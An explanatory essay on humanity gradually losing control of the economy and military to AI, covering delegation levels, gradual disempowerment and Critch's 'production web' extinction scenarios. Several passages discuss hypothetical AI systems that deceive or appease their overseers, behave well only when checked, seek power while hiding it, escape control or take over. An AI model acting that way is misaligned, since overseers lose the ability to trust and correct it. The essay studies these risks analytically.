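# Loss of Human Control over the Economy and Military to Machines: Catastrophic Risk or Acceptable Transition?

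## What it means to lose control of an economy or an army

Firms, markets, governments and armed forces already delegate some decisions to automated systems, such as which parcel goes on which truck or which incoming missile to shoot at. Delegation means letting a system decide on someone's behalf, with or without a human check on each decision. Loss of human control over the economy and the military would mean that delegation had continued until machines made most of the decisions that matter. The questions are whether that outcome would be terrible and, if so, when someone should have stopped it.

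For now, delegation to machines is growing. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that having a human check the machine's decisions is today's default, and many expected looser supervision later. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to build confidence first and then "incrementally release the human". Two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command for the US military, an internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines to firm it up (Vincent, 2026).

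### A ladder of delegation

Take a delivery company, and a unit that defends a city against aircraft and missiles. Each can hand over more or less.

| Rung | The delivery company | The air-defence unit |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | Software suggests routes; a manager draws up the plan | The computer labels a radar track; the crew judges whether it is hostile and fires |
| The machine decides and a human approves | The software draws up the plan; no truck leaves until the manager signs | The system picks a target and holds fire until an operator authorises the shot |
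| The machine decides and a human may veto | The plan runs every morning unless the manager stops it | The system fires unless an operator halts it |
| The machine decides and nobody checks | The software plans, hires and buys trucks; nobody looks at single decisions | The crew switches the system on and leaves |
| Nobody could take the decision back | The planners are gone, suppliers deal only with the software, and a week without it would ruin the company | Attacks come too fast for any crew, and switching the system off would mean losing the city |

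The US Army's Patriot missile system, in service since 1984, can be switched between two levels of human control. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an engineering psychologist's account of more than 35 years with the system, explains that Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator halts it in automatic mode. Air defence was early to limit operators to a veto because missiles leave people so little time to respond. The US directive on autonomous weapons that the Department of Defense replaced in 2023 already allowed human-supervised weapons to select targets, other than people, in local defence against sudden or massed attacks.

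In military usage, a human who must approve an action is "in the loop", and one who can veto it is "on the loop". When a weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention, the human is "out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the current Pentagon directive reserves the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" for this last case. People routinely confuse these categories, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The definitions may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

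*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) applies a similar scale to office software. It ranks AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, by what they leave for the user to do. At the second-highest level of autonomy, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it fails, meets a high risk or needs permission. At the highest level, the user is an observer, with activity logs and an emergency off switch. One organisation can use several levels at once. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of how programmers set up such agents, found human approval in 36% of the set-ups, concentrated on actions that were destructive or involved money, live systems or the outside world.

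The level of human control over a weapon can differ between paper and practice. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado. Commanders then had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that a system in automatic mode could not fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready, which in effect restored human approval. Later, a false missile track appeared, and a battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The officer did not know, or did not remember, that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher fired at once, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18. Hawley concludes from his years with Patriot that an automated system run by a badly trained crew is fully automated, regardless of the procedures in its manual.

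Companies can lose control in the same way, with less at stake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Starbucks promotion in South Korea. Many people read its slogan, reportedly written by a generative AI tool, as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and the slogan was reportedly added later without being submitted for approval.

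The bottom row of the table covers what people could still do, regardless of what they are doing now. A company that has stopped reviewing its software's decisions may still be able to hire reviewers next month. The payments firm Klarna did roughly this. It gave two-thirds of its customer-service chats to an AI assistant and shrank its workforce, then began hiring people again after service got worse in unusual cases. There is a separate dispute over how to recognise the point of no return, after which humans could no longer take back control without unbearable losses.

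### Control as setting and reaching goals

Much writing on AI uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues start from what people want instead. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world that someone desires. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it comes whatever anyone does. Nobody who wins an honest lottery controlled the draw, since luck is not reliable. A person, a company or a state can be in control, and each needs four things:

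- It must be able to set goals and to change them. A deadlocked parliament cannot, however healthy its members.
- It needs a working control loop, which means sensing what is going on, deciding, acting, and sensing again. The false missile track of 2003 broke the loop at the sensing step.
- It needs enough capacity to respond to whatever the world does, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A defence that can stop any single missile may still fail against a thousand at once.
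- Its parts must pursue compatible goals. A driver who steals the parcels has excellent control of the truck, and the company has lost control of the delivery.

Capacity and compatibility trade off against each other. A company that gives its drivers or its software more discretion can cope with more surprises, but it also gives them more room to pursue something else. This tradeoff explains much of both the appeal of delegation and the worry about it.

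Control in this sense is always control of some goal by somebody. Chin and colleagues define it as a function f(g, s) that takes a goal g and a system s for reaching it, and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably reach it. The answer can be "yes" for a goal and "no" for one of its sub-goals. If a delivery driver skids off the road, the company loses control of the truck but can still make the delivery by sending another. If an earthquake stops most of its drivers, it loses control of the delivery as well. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but it had five, and too few lifeboats, so the damage to the hull led to the deaths of most of the passengers. By the same reasoning, a general staff that no longer picks targets may still control everything it cares about, provided it can still set the aims of the war and reach them.

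People can also lose what they wanted even when each machine does what its user set it up to do. Two booksellers on Amazon each used software to adjust their prices, and the two programs reacted to each other until one book was priced at more than $23 million and neither seller could sell it. Courts face a more serious version of this problem, because AI makes fake evidence cheap to produce while checking it remains expensive. No AI system has gained control of a court, and the people who make the fakes get what they ask for, but the court becomes less able to find out what happened.

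This definition is so wide that it counts a missed train as a loss of control, as Chin and colleagues readily accept, so the phrase alone does not show that anything bad has occurred. The definition is also hard to apply to humanity as a whole. Humanity has no government and no agreed aims, and some writers argue that it never had control and so has none to lose. Chin and colleagues can point to the ozone layer in response. People noticed that it was thinning and agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and it began to recover. One success is weak evidence that humanity has a lasting ability to control such outcomes, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that humanity never had any control.

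### Power, and three ways of losing it

"Power" is similarly ambiguous. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the ability to take a broad range of actions. One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to through money, and patients gain some through better health. So machines becoming more powerful does not imply that people become less so. That conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that machines and people compete for a scarce resource.

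Bales then distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment. Domination is being subject to another's illegitimate power. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains has power over the players but does not dominate them, because they consent and the training is for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

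These three forms of lost control do not always occur together. People in a rich country whose machines governed it well could live very well and have no influence over its future. A dictator who ruled through a robot army might ruin the lives of nearly everyone without disenfranchising humanity in Bales's sense, because a human would still be directing its future. Bales writes about a takeover, in which AI systems seize power, but incapacitation and disenfranchisement seem no different if people give the power away. It is less clear whether people would then be dominated, because power that they knowingly granted and could revoke resembles the coach's. Bales mostly sets aside how bad each form would be, but notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's.

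### How much people lose, and for how long

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. It distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which humans stay well off but control a shrinking share of wealth and decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

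A hypothetical example shows how relative disempowerment can become absolute. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people command 90 of them. The economy then grows to 1,000 units, while the human share falls to a fifth. People are relatively disempowered, because four-fifths of the economy now serves other purposes, even though they have 200 units, more than twice what they had before. If machines then bid up the price of land and energy until necessities cost five times as much, those 200 units buy only as many necessities as 40 did before, and people with a small share of them may go hungry. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct the economy's resources to ends it chose, though someone who cares mainly about living standards need not agree.

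Whether machines would use their share on people's behalf depends partly on alignment, the degree to which an AI system tries to do what the person or body it serves wants. Air Canada's chatbot was misaligned in a small way in 2022, when it promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy ruled out. Alignment doesn't determine whom a system serves, so a perfectly aligned missile battery could defend a tyrant's palace or a hospital. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, calling an economy aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. They need both senses because they think AI systems that do what their designers intend could still produce an economy that fails people in general.

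An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Absolute disempowerment would qualify if it were permanent. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what one thinks that potential is for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Bales quotes, refers instead to the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth, which might include machines. A flourishing machine civilisation with no humans in it might therefore not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, though it clearly would be under the definition that names humanity.

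### Owning, operating and benefiting

Owning a system means having the legal right to sell it, change it or switch it off. Operating it means making its decisions, and benefiting from it means receiving what it produces. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares in the delivery company owns a small part of it, makes none of its decisions, and benefits from both the dividends and the parcels. Armies also split these roles. After the loss of the F-18, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The Army kept its launchers and crews, but somebody else decided when they could fire.

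A machine-run economy could put most people in the teacher's position. Kulveit and colleagues accept that humans might live well on capital income, state redistribution or a universal basic income while having less and less say in economic decisions. Their security would depend on what ownership still allowed them to do. A shareholder who cannot follow what the company does, and could not replace the software that runs it, has little more than a legal title. Kulveit and colleagues also mention AI systems that "effectively own themselves", which would leave humans without even the title. They compare the extreme outcome to an industrial farm, where cattle get food and shelter from a system they neither understand nor influence.

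Five positions differ over which of these roles humans must keep:

- On one view, competition between machine-run firms could carry the economy beyond anyone's direction and use up what people need to live.
- Those who warn of gradual disempowerment hold that institutions look after people largely because they depend on them, and that this protection would fade once machines did the work.
- Advocates of a handoff would deliberately give AI systems most high-stakes decisions, provided that the systems served human interests.
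- Successionists accept machines as humanity's heirs, even if humans no longer own, decide or benefit.
- Defenders of human decision-making would use machines widely and keep the final say with people.

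## Risk from competition between machine-run firms

In a machine-run firm, software makes the management decisions, regardless of who owns the company. Some writers think a market full of such firms could push people out of the economy and eventually kill them just through each firm trying to keep up with its rivals, even if nobody wanted that outcome and no machine rebelled.

### The ascended economy

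The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described an early version of this worry in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), using the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company pursues profit, but everyone involved wants the profit for the sake of something else. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders want a comfortable retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car and drives her child to soccer practice.

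Alexander then removes these people one at a time. The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with business software. Each change raises profits, so ordinary shareholders would approve. Next, an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies that sold to other automated companies. Alexander calls such an economy "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless", because it would grow by every usual measure but its output would no longer go to anybody.

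Alexander recognises that the final steps are the hardest to believe, because a firm without human workers still needs customers and owners. The first companies had to sell to people, later companies to those companies, and so on, so every supply chain should end with a human buyer. Ownership should also end with a human investor, however many funds stand in between. Alexander thinks people could drop out of these chains only by accident.

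Machine-run firms could accidentally form a closed loop. Suppose one company makes mining robots and sells them for steel, while another uses mining robots to produce steel and sells it for more robots. The two could keep trading and expanding without any outside customer. Alexander does not know whether a whole economy could fall into such a loop, and points out that nobody would have a reason to finance one. His closest real example is the pair of Amazon sellers whose programs bid up the price of a book without producing any goods.

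Another possible accident is drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people it serves, and each layer departs slightly from what the next one wants, the mine could end up serving nobody. For example, if each layer preserved 99% of the original purpose, a hundred layers would preserve about 37%. This assumes that the errors add up instead of cancelling out, and that customers keep paying for things they didn't quite want.

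Alexander also doubted that this would happen. He expected a laboratory to produce superintelligent AI before anyone could build an economy around weaker systems. His worry about regulation depends less on the details of the scenario. Companies already look for loopholes in rules that cost them money, and a machine-run firm would have only the scruples someone had programmed into it. It might also have no office. Alexander imagined a ride-hailing program that takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. The government could arrest the programmer, but to close the business it would have to arrest every driver and passenger. Regulating such firms would therefore require aligning their software, which Alexander considered very hard.

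### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a way for the loop to close without an accident. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a "production web", a network of automated companies that can trade and produce without human input. In the first version of the story, it forms as follows:

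1. Software companies sell management assistants, which read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them.
2. Firms that automate little of their decision-making fall behind, so the others copy the leaders.
3. The most automated firms also negotiate fastest. Those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading with one another, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Between them they can supply everything they need.
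4. Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Since goods are cheap and plentiful, nobody can show a court that the firms harm consumers.
5. People come to depend on the firms for basic needs. Even the boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone is certain, people can no longer stop them.
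6. The firms use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

Critch later retold this story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). For much of the story, average quality of life rises in almost every country, and many workers leave their jobs with severance packages, some of them able to retire. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that job losses and extinction are basically one issue and would probably happen together. Many people regard job losses as a realistic problem and extinction as science fiction.

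Critch and Russell compare humanity's dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and must protect the trees. In their best ending, people shut the web down but suffer decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. Dependence alone could therefore make the loss of control irreversible, long before the machines could defeat people by force.

The original story does not make clear why firms would destroy farmland while people still wanted food. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives a more ordinary explanation, in which covering fields with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing crops and people cannot afford to outbid the machines. By then robots are the main consumers as well as the main producers, which also solves Alexander's problem of the missing customers. But the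 robots become independent buyers only because governments have made them legal persons, which legislators could refuse to do. Competition causes much of the damage, but only after that decision. The paper presents the story as a possibility to avoid and does not estimate how likely it is.

### Why three versions end the same way

Critch tells the 2021 story in several versions that differ in who does what. In version 1a, described above, managers automate first. In version 1b, engineers automate first with coding assistants, and one of the automated firms later builds the management software. In version 1c, human institutions resist more. Banks keep pace by automating, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When some people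 ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find that this would require a civil war against both the firms and the people who depend on them.

All three versions end in extinction because the same pressure operates in each. Whoever automates a task first takes business from those who have not, and it matters little whether the task is management, engineering or banking. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that strongly tends to run its course regardless of which agents carry out which steps.

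Critch's everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever happens to be in front picks the route, and the people in front can change several times. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to talk the whole group out of going. Similarly, shutting down or aligning one company might achieve little, because a competitor would take over its customers. Critch sees a similar structure in wars, when countries deter threats with threats. He does not think all such processes are bad, and he endorses, for instance, a proposal for companies to compete at supplying regulation.

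The idea explains why people could foresee an outcome without knowing who would bring it about. But three stories with the same ending are weak evidence about real economies, since Critch wrote all three. He also assumes that banks and governments eventually fall behind, and says it doesn't matter how or when. One reader who admired the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist automation. The restaurant example also fits the theory better than an economy would, because the friends all want dinner, whereas hardly anyone in the production web wants the outcome it is heading toward.

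### The automated chief executive

In the discussion after the post, Critch described how competition could weaken a company's control over its software. A board appoints an automated chief executive and meets with it regularly to review its decisions. These meetings keep the software closer to what the board wants, but they slow the company down, so the board tells it to act on its own more often. The software may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Rival boards do the same, and every board wishes the others would stop.

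Suppose two companies each hold five check-ins a week, and cancelling one wins a company 2% of the market from its rival. The first company cancels a check-in and gains 2%. The second does the same and wins the 2% back. After five rounds, each company has its original market share and no check-ins. Each cancellation made sense given what the rival had done or might do next, yet both boards would have preferred to keep all five. They could try to agree on a minimum, but antitrust law, which Critch mentions as an obstacle, may prevent such deals between competitors. The boards can still set goals, but they are losing the ability to notice when a goal needs changing.

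Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, did not accept that this chief executive was aligned. He considered a system clearly misaligned if it kept its board content from day to day while drifting ever further from what the board really wanted, or if it behaved well only when somebody could check. An aligned firm could automate completely, trade as fast as its rivals, and still hand the proceeds to its shareholders. Competition therefore does not explain why owners stop receiving any of what their firms produce, though it might explain why the firms produce so much.

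Christiano also asked what an aligned chief executive would be doing as things went wrong. It could explain to the board where things were heading. If food was running short, it could work as hard to secure food as other machines worked to secure electricity. He also thought that looking after people would cost firms so little that rivals who stopped doing so would gain ground extremely slowly. This argument depends on how much each side saves and reinvests. The researcher Carl Shulman added that governments would have their own aligned advisers, who would warn leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. A handful of powerful states could then force companies to slow down.

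Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating "almost perfectly aligned" as "aligned" is dangerous. A system that is 99.99% reliable at each step has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. He agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but thought ignoring them could bring a larger advantage early on, while several powers were racing. He saw the underlying failure as one of bargaining. Automated firms find it easier to agree on simple goals, such as producing more, than on complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values, so over time the simple goals displace the complicated ones. He conceded that he should have said more plainly in the stories that this was a bargaining failure.

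Christiano asked for an example. He argued that an American manufacturer would lose out by freely sharing its best techniques with a Chinese rival, and questioned why the two countries' industries would cooperate better than the countries themselves do. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. Such a deal could help both companies, but it doesn't explain why their owners would end up worse off.

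Christiano's objection succeeds against Critch's first version of the production web story. That version requires machines to do things their owners would forbid if they understood them, and competition alone does not explain why machines would do so. But Critch's example of company boards shows a weakness in Christiano's position. How aligned a system is in use depends partly on how much speed its owner will give up, so a company might knowingly run a less aligned system than it could. Better alignment research would narrow this gap by making oversight less burdensome, but it would not remove the incentive to skimp.

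Neither Christiano nor Critch measured what check-ins with a board cost or achieve. Christiano is mostly right if software can learn a board's wishes well enough to follow them unsupervised, because the firm then loses little by cancelling the check-ins. But if a board discovers what it wants only by seeing what has gone wrong, the check-ins are essential, and the race Critch describes would destroy something valuable.

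This kind of catastrophe may require failures of both alignment and coordination. Critch quotes a passage by Katja Grace about a businessman, Bob, who knowingly lets AI use up the future's resources because his own company benefits. The bad outcome in that example required both a careless owner and a misaligned system. Critch also agreed with a reader that fixing either problem would make the production web much less plausible.

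### How the odds changed

In the same discussion in 2021, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom this century, each giving up control over its technology until humanity died out. He gave at most about a 3% chance that a single AI system would take over the world. He said both estimates had fallen over the previous three years because AI researchers were discussing the dangers more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

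By October 2024, Critch was far more pessimistic, and in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* he put the chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI at about 85%. Of this, 35 percentage points came from losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems able to do essentially all the work that people do. The other 50 came from what he calls industrial dehumanisation, in which people keep control of the first AGIs and then gradually cede the Earth to them. He expected most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. Replying to a reader there, he explained that he added the two figures because he had counted any case in which an escaped AGI builds the machine economy under the 35%.

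Critch's later estimate of 50% is consistent with his earlier one of at least 10%. But his estimate of the risk of a disaster from a single system rose from at most 3% to 35%, if what he earlier called a takeover is roughly the same as losing control of an early AGI. He gives reasons for the later numbers but no calculation behind them.

Critch's explanation of the slow disaster also changed. In his 2021 account, every board wished the others would stop. In 2024, he expected extinction because between 1% and 10% of people would tolerate it and would gain power as the economy automated. As evidence, he says he has met a surprising number of AI developers who seem to feel this way. This partly answers Christiano, since a machine can be perfectly aligned with an owner who doesn't mind humanity dying out. But it also weakens the claim that competition alone could remove humans, because the argument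 now depends on some people being willing to let it happen. A reader pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. If so, the difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on how to prevent it.

Christiano has also become more worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, from September 2026, he estimates a 4% risk over the next year and 15% over the next three. His main fear is that AI will soon take over AI research and improve very quickly, while developers still train it in ways that could lead it to seek power and hide what it has done. He does not discuss an economy of machine-run firms, but he writes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination both within and between countries. Like Critch, he therefore does not expect technical alignment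 work to be enough by itself.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that Critch is now executive director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose founding Tsimerman announced in September 2026, and that Christiano is one of its advisers. The institute starts from the premise that nobody rigorously understands what it would mean for AI to be safe, even in theory. The argument between Critch and Christiano over whether the chief executive counted as aligned is a fair illustration of this lack of understanding.

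### Slowing the race before firms can do without people

If competition is the cause, the remedy has to address competition before firms can run without people. In 2021, Critch proposed reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to interact, alongside work on making individual systems care about human survival. He acknowledged that nobody had yet determined what level would be tolerable in any given industry. In the example of the two companies, if a law required both to keep their five check-ins, neither would lose market share by doing so.

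Such a law would have to cover every serious rival. In version 1c, firms move to the countries with the loosest rules, and Critch and Russell worry that rules adopted in only a few places may only move harmful algorithms elsewhere. They propose regulating algorithms much as governments regulate food and drugs, and making companies account for their use of computing power as they do for money. They also want one or more institutions to monitor how automated systems interact worldwide and assess whether humanity could still shut them down or redirect them. Audits of individual companies could miss the danger, because each firm might look harmless while the group stopped depending on human customers. A regulator could instead track how much firms in mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing still depended on human workers and buyers.

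Research on groups of AI systems has attracted more money since 2021, when Critch complained that technical researchers concerned with extinction were neglecting it. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint funding call of up to $10 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* justifies the call partly by pointing to failures that arise only when AI systems interact, such as collusion. It lists a 2020 work by Critch and David Krueger among its intellectual forerunners. Shulman was sceptical of such research in 2021 because he thought aligned AI systems could do it themselves once they were clever enough.

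By 2024, Critch was putting most of his effort into business. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he argues that humanity should permanently protect industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries would have a commercial reason to lobby for keeping people alive and well. He wants humanity to capture its regulators, as other special interests do. He founded a company that helps patients research their health questions and prepare for doctors' appointments. For the nearer danger of losing control of an early AGI, he favours a rigid ban on fully automated AI research.

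Readers doubted that the plan would work. One expected machine-run industries to take so many resources that nothing would be left for healthcare, even if humans still ran it. Another asked how people could keep regulators on their side once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch replied that he had no model for that case. He wrote that people must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines to survive, so any protection would have to be in place while they still had enough power to enforce it.

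## Risk from institutions that no longer need people

Critch hoped to protect people while they still had enough power to enforce the protection. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain where that power comes from and why it could fade. They think governments and markets treat people fairly well largely because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If machines ended that dependence, the main reason for that good treatment would disappear, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. The paper appeared in January 2025, and later that year they presented a version at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

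### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Large systems such as governments and economies respond to what people do and mostly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them this way. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also rely on human labour and thinking.
3. If the systems relied less on people, both kinds of influence would weaken, and the results could drift away from what people want.
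4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may be better at earning those rewards.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others. A company can use money to win favourable laws, for instance, and the laws to make more money.
6. If several systems drifted at once, people would probably become unable to command resources or influence events, and might eventually be unable to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

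The argument is new mainly because the paper treats society's reliance on human labour and thinking as an implicit form of alignment. This reliance is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

In a remote town where nearly everyone works at one mine, the mining company might help pay for a clinic and a school because sick miners dig less and it will need new miners in twenty years. It may do so without caring about anyone in the town. If robots take over the digging, the clinic and school become pure costs to the company, and the residents can no longer strike to keep them open. They can still elect a council that taxes the mine, but both services then depend entirely on that council.

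A ruler or an employer can depend on people and still treat them terribly, as plantation owners in the American South did with the people they enslaved. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while relying on people, but argue that such systems eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. That can take a long time, though. Slavery in the Americas lasted more than three centuries. Dependence seems to protect people well only when they can refuse to cooperate.

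Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. This is weak evidence that institutions would provide for people they no longer need, because pensioners vote and the workers who support them expect to retire one day. Nobody knows whether the spending would continue in a country without workers.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' starting assumption that today's institutions mostly serve people. If they have overrated these institutions, the rest of their argument needs re-examining, because their remedies rely on the same institutions to correct mistakes. People would then have less to lose from automation, but also fewer ways to respond to it.

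David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, defended the historical claim in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He thinks Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries "because they've needed us". In his view, countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies, so democracy spread partly through competition. Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in these subjects and hopes to provoke historians and economists into doing better.

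### Wages, spending and investment

People influence an economy by working, buying things and deciding what to build next. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people free to move to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people in almost all tasks, including management, art and companionship. Managers who kept employing people would then lose out to competitors who used AI instead.

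Suppose the mining town produces 100 units a year. Residents receive 60 as wages, and shareholders who live elsewhere receive 40. Builders and grocers compete for the residents' 60. If robots cut total wages to 6, the residents' spending can support only a tenth as many builders and grocers, and the shareholders decide where the other 94 units go. Residents lose most of their bargaining power as workers and most of their influence as customers.

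But the shareholders are still people, so falling wages alone would move economic influence from workers to owners, not to machines. For machines to gain influence, owners would also have to stop directing their investments, which they may have good reason to do. If software picks investments better than any fund manager, an owner who chooses their own will earn less than one who lets the software choose. Software would then decide whether the next billion went into homes or data centres, and owners would see only the returns.

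Wiblin asked Duvenaud why owning AI systems wouldn't be a strong protection for humans, since the profits would go to the owners. Duvenaud compared the owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as he understands, they became slightly poorer in absolute terms. He also gave the example of kings, who had once owned everything but became figureheads.

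The comparison is only partly convincing. The aristocrats owned land but not the factories, whereas in Wiblin's example people own the AI systems themselves. Kings are a closer match, because they lost control of something that was nominally theirs. Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep a small income from the machine economy forever, but he thought they would be in a very vulnerable position. How well capital income or taxes on AI could protect people is a separate dispute.

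### What a state gets from its citizens

A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Suppose a government spends 10 units on a school and later collects an extra 15 in tax because the pupils grow up to earn more. Even a government that cared only about revenue would build the school. If nearly all its revenue came from taxing AI companies, the school would return almost nothing, and the government would build it only if it cared about the children or feared opposition from their parents.

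*How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to worries about gradual disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute money to people who lose their jobs. But a vote works only because other people act on it. When a president loses an election and refuses to leave, clerks certify the result, judges uphold it, and soldiers can refuse orders to overturn it. Automating those jobs would leave the election in place but remove many of the people who enforce the result. If software also drafted, interpreted and applied the law, citizens might need software of their own to find out what the rules were.

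Duvenaud expects the early stages to look good. Politicians already rely on advisers, and politicians who take advice from AI will probably represent their voters better, at least for a while. He expects many of them to promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge, and then find that they cannot, because keeping the promise would make their country fall behind others. Voters would replace them with someone who made the same promise. He points out that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

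Duvenaud also thinks mass unemployment could lead to repression. Governments can tolerate protests today partly because most people have jobs and cannot block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of the population were free all day, he thinks a state that allowed protest as freely as states do now would collapse. Governments would also lose less by restricting people's movements, since they would no longer need them to get to work.

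Wiblin saw a tension in the argument, which seems to make the same people both powerless and unusually good at making trouble. Duvenaud agreed and said the trouble would provoke the crackdown. But a government need not crack down if it can afford to give the protesters what they want, which a very productive machine economy might allow. Duvenaud answered that people living on a fixed pot of state benefits would compete for shares of it, and would have less reason to want their neighbours to be free and influential. He conceded that they could also campaign together for a larger pot.

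### How the economy and the state could disable each other's repairs

Governments can use taxes, labour laws or antitrust cases to step in when markets treat people badly, and people can strike or stop paying taxes when governments do. Kulveit and colleagues worry that automation would damage both remedies at the same time.

In the mining town, automation could weaken both the council's ability to correct the market and the residents' ability to correct the council. After the robots arrive, the council might try to make the company pay for the clinic. But by then the mine provides most of the council's revenue, and the company can threaten to invest elsewhere or fund rival candidates. If the council backs down, the company keeps more money for the next dispute. If the council then stops listening to residents, they have little leverage, because they have no work to withhold and the council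 collects little tax from them.

How far such a process goes depends on how strongly economic and political influence affect each other. If people lost half a point of political influence for each point of economic influence they lost, and vice versa, an initial economic loss of 10 points would lead to a further economic loss of 2.5 points, then about 0.6, and the total would level off at around 13.3. If each point lost in one led to a full point lost in the other, every round would take away another 10 points until people had no influence left.

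Kulveit and colleagues show that the two losses could worsen each other, but they do not estimate the size of these effects. The interaction would make the total loss greater than either alone, but the total would not necessarily keep growing. The same connections can also help people recover. If a state shares out money from automated firms, people can use some of it to organise in defence of the arrangement. Decline is the likely outcome only if competition would usually overpower such efforts.

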